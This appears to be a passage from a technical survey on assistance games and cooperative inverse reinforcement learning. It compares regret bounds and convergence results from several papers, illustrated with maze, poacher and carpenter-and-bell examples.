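The algorithm was tested on a seven-by-seven maze in which a simulated human steers a cart towards three rewards. The machine doesn't know where the rewards are, but it can unlock two of the four doors around the cart at each step. After a few episodes, it had far lower regret than a method that had seen the human respond to only one policy. With a soft-optimal human at λ = 0.1, more runs in the same maze improved the estimate of the reward, but runs in new mazes improved it much more. The results are averages over only five or ten runs. A soft-optimal human also makes planning harder, because there may be no single announced policy that is best from every starting state.

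*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) obtains a rate, but for players who don't share a reward. A leader announces a policy, and a soft-optimal follower with known temperature responds. The paper applies this to rangers and poachers. Suppose rangers patrol a valley on half of all days. One poacher gains 4 there when the rangers are away and loses 2 when they are present, while another gains 1 either way. Both gain 1 on average, so they behave identically for as long as this schedule continues. If the rangers came every day, only the second would still gain by poaching there.

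Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no amount of data from one fixed policy guarantees that the leader will do well. When the leader chooses its policies to be informative, its loss after K interactions is of order d/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of weights in the follower's reward. They also construct games in which every method loses at least

(1/44) × (leader's largest reward) × √(d/K)

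on average for some follower, provided that d is at least 32 and K at least 4d. With 50 weights, reducing this loss to 1 percent of the largest reward takes about 260 interactions. Halving it again takes four times as many.

### Convergence without a rate

In much more general cooperative games, a robot can still learn to cooperate, but only in the limit. In these CIRL games, neither player observes the other's actions directly, and the environment can be almost anything a computer could simulate. If the robot uses Thompson sampling, repeatedly drawing one environment from its current beliefs and acting optimally for that environment, the pair will come ever closer to an equilibrium, where neither player can gain much by changing strategy alone. This holds if the human eventually plays optimally and if, whenever the robot keeps misjudging the value of its behaviour by more than ε, the human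 keeps losing more than ε by not correcting it.

This guarantee doesn't specify the number of rounds. Most of the difficulty is in the assumption about correction, which presupposes that teaching is possible and worth the effort. The equilibrium may also be poor. In the kitchen example where the robot watches for one evening, Maya and Tom both washing up and the robot taking over regardless is an equilibrium. Nobody gains by deviating alone, but the average is 14.35, compared with 17.15 when they use the code.

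### Assistance regret

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give explicit rates for a simpler game, which has no states and which the players repeat for T rounds. Before play begins, nature fixes a preference θ for every round, and these may all differ. Each round then has three steps:

1. The human sees this round's θ and picks one of M_H actions.
2. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and picks one of M_A responses.
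3. Both see the reward for that action and response, which lies between 0 and 1.

The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, in which the human has one action for every preference and the assistant has one response to every action. For a fraction α, the assistance regret is

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward earned).

Suppose a carpenter needs one of six tools each day and can ring one of two bells. Her assistant then brings one of three boxes. The red box holds tools 1, 2 and 3, the blue box holds 4, 5 and 6, and the green box holds 2, 3, 4 and 5. The reward is 1 if the box contains the tool she needs. The best code always succeeds by assigning the red box to one bell and the blue box to the other. If the players first choose the green box because it holds the most tools, adding either of the other boxes covers only five of the six tools.

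With 100 boxes and ten bells, there are 17 trillion combinations of boxes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching them all by using diminishing returns, meaning that the more boxes a code already includes, the less another one adds. Their algorithm solves a smoothed version of the problem, in which the code can include fractions of a box, and then rounds the answer. This preserves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent, of the value, and that fraction is the α in their guarantees.

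**Why 63 percent is the limit.** Choosing boxes for the bells is the same problem as choosing k sets that together cover as many items as possible. In 1998, Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where k sets can cover everything from cases where no k sets cover noticeably more than 63 percent. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that a better learning algorithm would do exactly that:

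1. Turn the covering problem into a bell game, and draw the needed tool at random in every round.
2. Run the learning algorithm until its average regret is small. By assumption, this takes a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.
3. Calculate the exact success rate of every pair of policies that the algorithm used.
4. If k sets can cover everything, one of these pairs will probably succeed clearly more than 63 percent of the time. If they can't, no pair will.

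Therefore, no efficient algorithm can keep regret low for a larger α unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that appear intractable. This obstacle is purely computational, so it remains even if the players know every preference in advance.

The human runs an algorithm that uses all past preferences to plan for both players, and she plays her half of the plan. The assistant doesn't know the plan, so it learns by trial and error, separately for each bell, which box earns the most. It has to learn again whenever the plan changes, so the human's algorithm changes plans only on the order of √T times. This relearning makes the total regret grow as T^(3/4).

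The players can do better if they agree beforehand on a code for complete assistant policies and on a random string of actions that the human uses to announce a change of policy. If each player has ten actions and the game lasts four million rounds, the human needs 14 rounds to announce a change and another ten to send the new policy. The chance that the human ever produces the string by accident is at most one in four million. With this scheme, regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

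The table shows how many rounds these bounds require before the average regret is below 0.1, with ten actions for each player and all constant factors set to 1:

| | Main term of the bound | Rounds, ignoring logarithms | Rounds, with logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shared code | M_H^(5/4) M_A^(3/4) T^(3/4) log(M_A T) | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Shared code | M_H √(M_H M_A T) log(M_A T) log T | 4 × 10⁶ | 6 × 10¹¹ |

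At one round per second, 10¹² rounds would take over 30,000 years and 4 × 10⁶ would take 46 days. Even then, the pair is guaranteed only 63 percent of the best possible reward, minus 0.1. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the bound's dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so real pairs might need far fewer rounds.

These theorems don't bound how much an assistant can infer from behaviour alone. Without a shared code, the assistant learns from the reward it sees after each response, which a robot in the usual CIRL game can't use. If the carpenter's assistant never found out whether it had brought the right box, it couldn't learn what the bells mean. With a shared code, the assistant doesn't need to see the reward, but only because the human sends it complete instructions. In both cases, the human follows a prescribed algorithm that few people could carry out.

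Fixing the preferences in advance is essential, because an adversary who reacts to the players can keep them losing at a constant rate. Suppose a carpenter rings one of two bells to request one of three tools, and her assistant hands over one tool at a time. Each bell can bring at most one tool more than half the time, so she gets at least one of the three with a probability of at most one half. An adversary who knows how the players randomise can make her need that tool in every round. In hindsight, a fixed code that ignores the tool she needed least often would have succeeded in at least two-thirds of rounds. Compared with that code, the players therefore lose at least one-sixth per round on average, however long they play. With N tools and N − 1 bells, the loss is at least (N − 2)/(2N) per round.

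This calculation compares the players with the full optimum. If they are compared with 63 percent of the optimum instead, the same argument shows a lasting loss only when there are five or more tools. The proof that √T is the best possible rate also uses the full optimum. It relies on a guessing game with two nearly equally likely answers, where random guessing already earns more than 63 percent of the optimum. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a faster rate for the 63 percent guarantee that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove.

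### What the bounds have in common

The bounds on cooperation are hard to compare because they give the learner different information:

| Result | What the learner observes | What it learns | Who chooses the tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information limit | Error-free choices among M actions | At most T log₂ M bits about the reward | Anyone except the human |
| One-round assistance (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac) | One action by a nearly perfect teacher | The goal, if the game is action-separable | Given in advance |
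| Optimal teaching (Brown and Niekum) | Selected optimal actions | Every reward weighting that fits the full policy | A teacher who knows the reward |
| Repeated IRL (Amin, Jiang and Singh) | The optimal policy after each surprise | How to act, with a limited number of surprises | Anyone, including an adversary |
| Interactive IRL (Kleine Büning and colleagues) | The human's full response to each announced policy | How to cooperate, and the reward if control is complete | The learner, as far as its power allows |
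| Strategic games (Bergerault and colleagues) | Sampled responses to each announced policy | A good policy for the leader, with loss of order d/√K | The learner |
| Assistance regret, no shared code (Ananthakrishnan and colleagues) | Human actions and the reward received | Good responses to each action | Nature, before play begins |
| Assistance regret, shared code (Ananthakrishnan and colleagues) | Human actions that include coded instructions | The policy that the human sends | Nature, before play begins |

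None of these results gives a rate for the setting CIRL was designed to describe, in which a robot sees only a person's actions, shares no agreed code with her, and helps her over many steps while her preference stays fixed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list long interactions under a fixed preference among the extensions still to be worked out.
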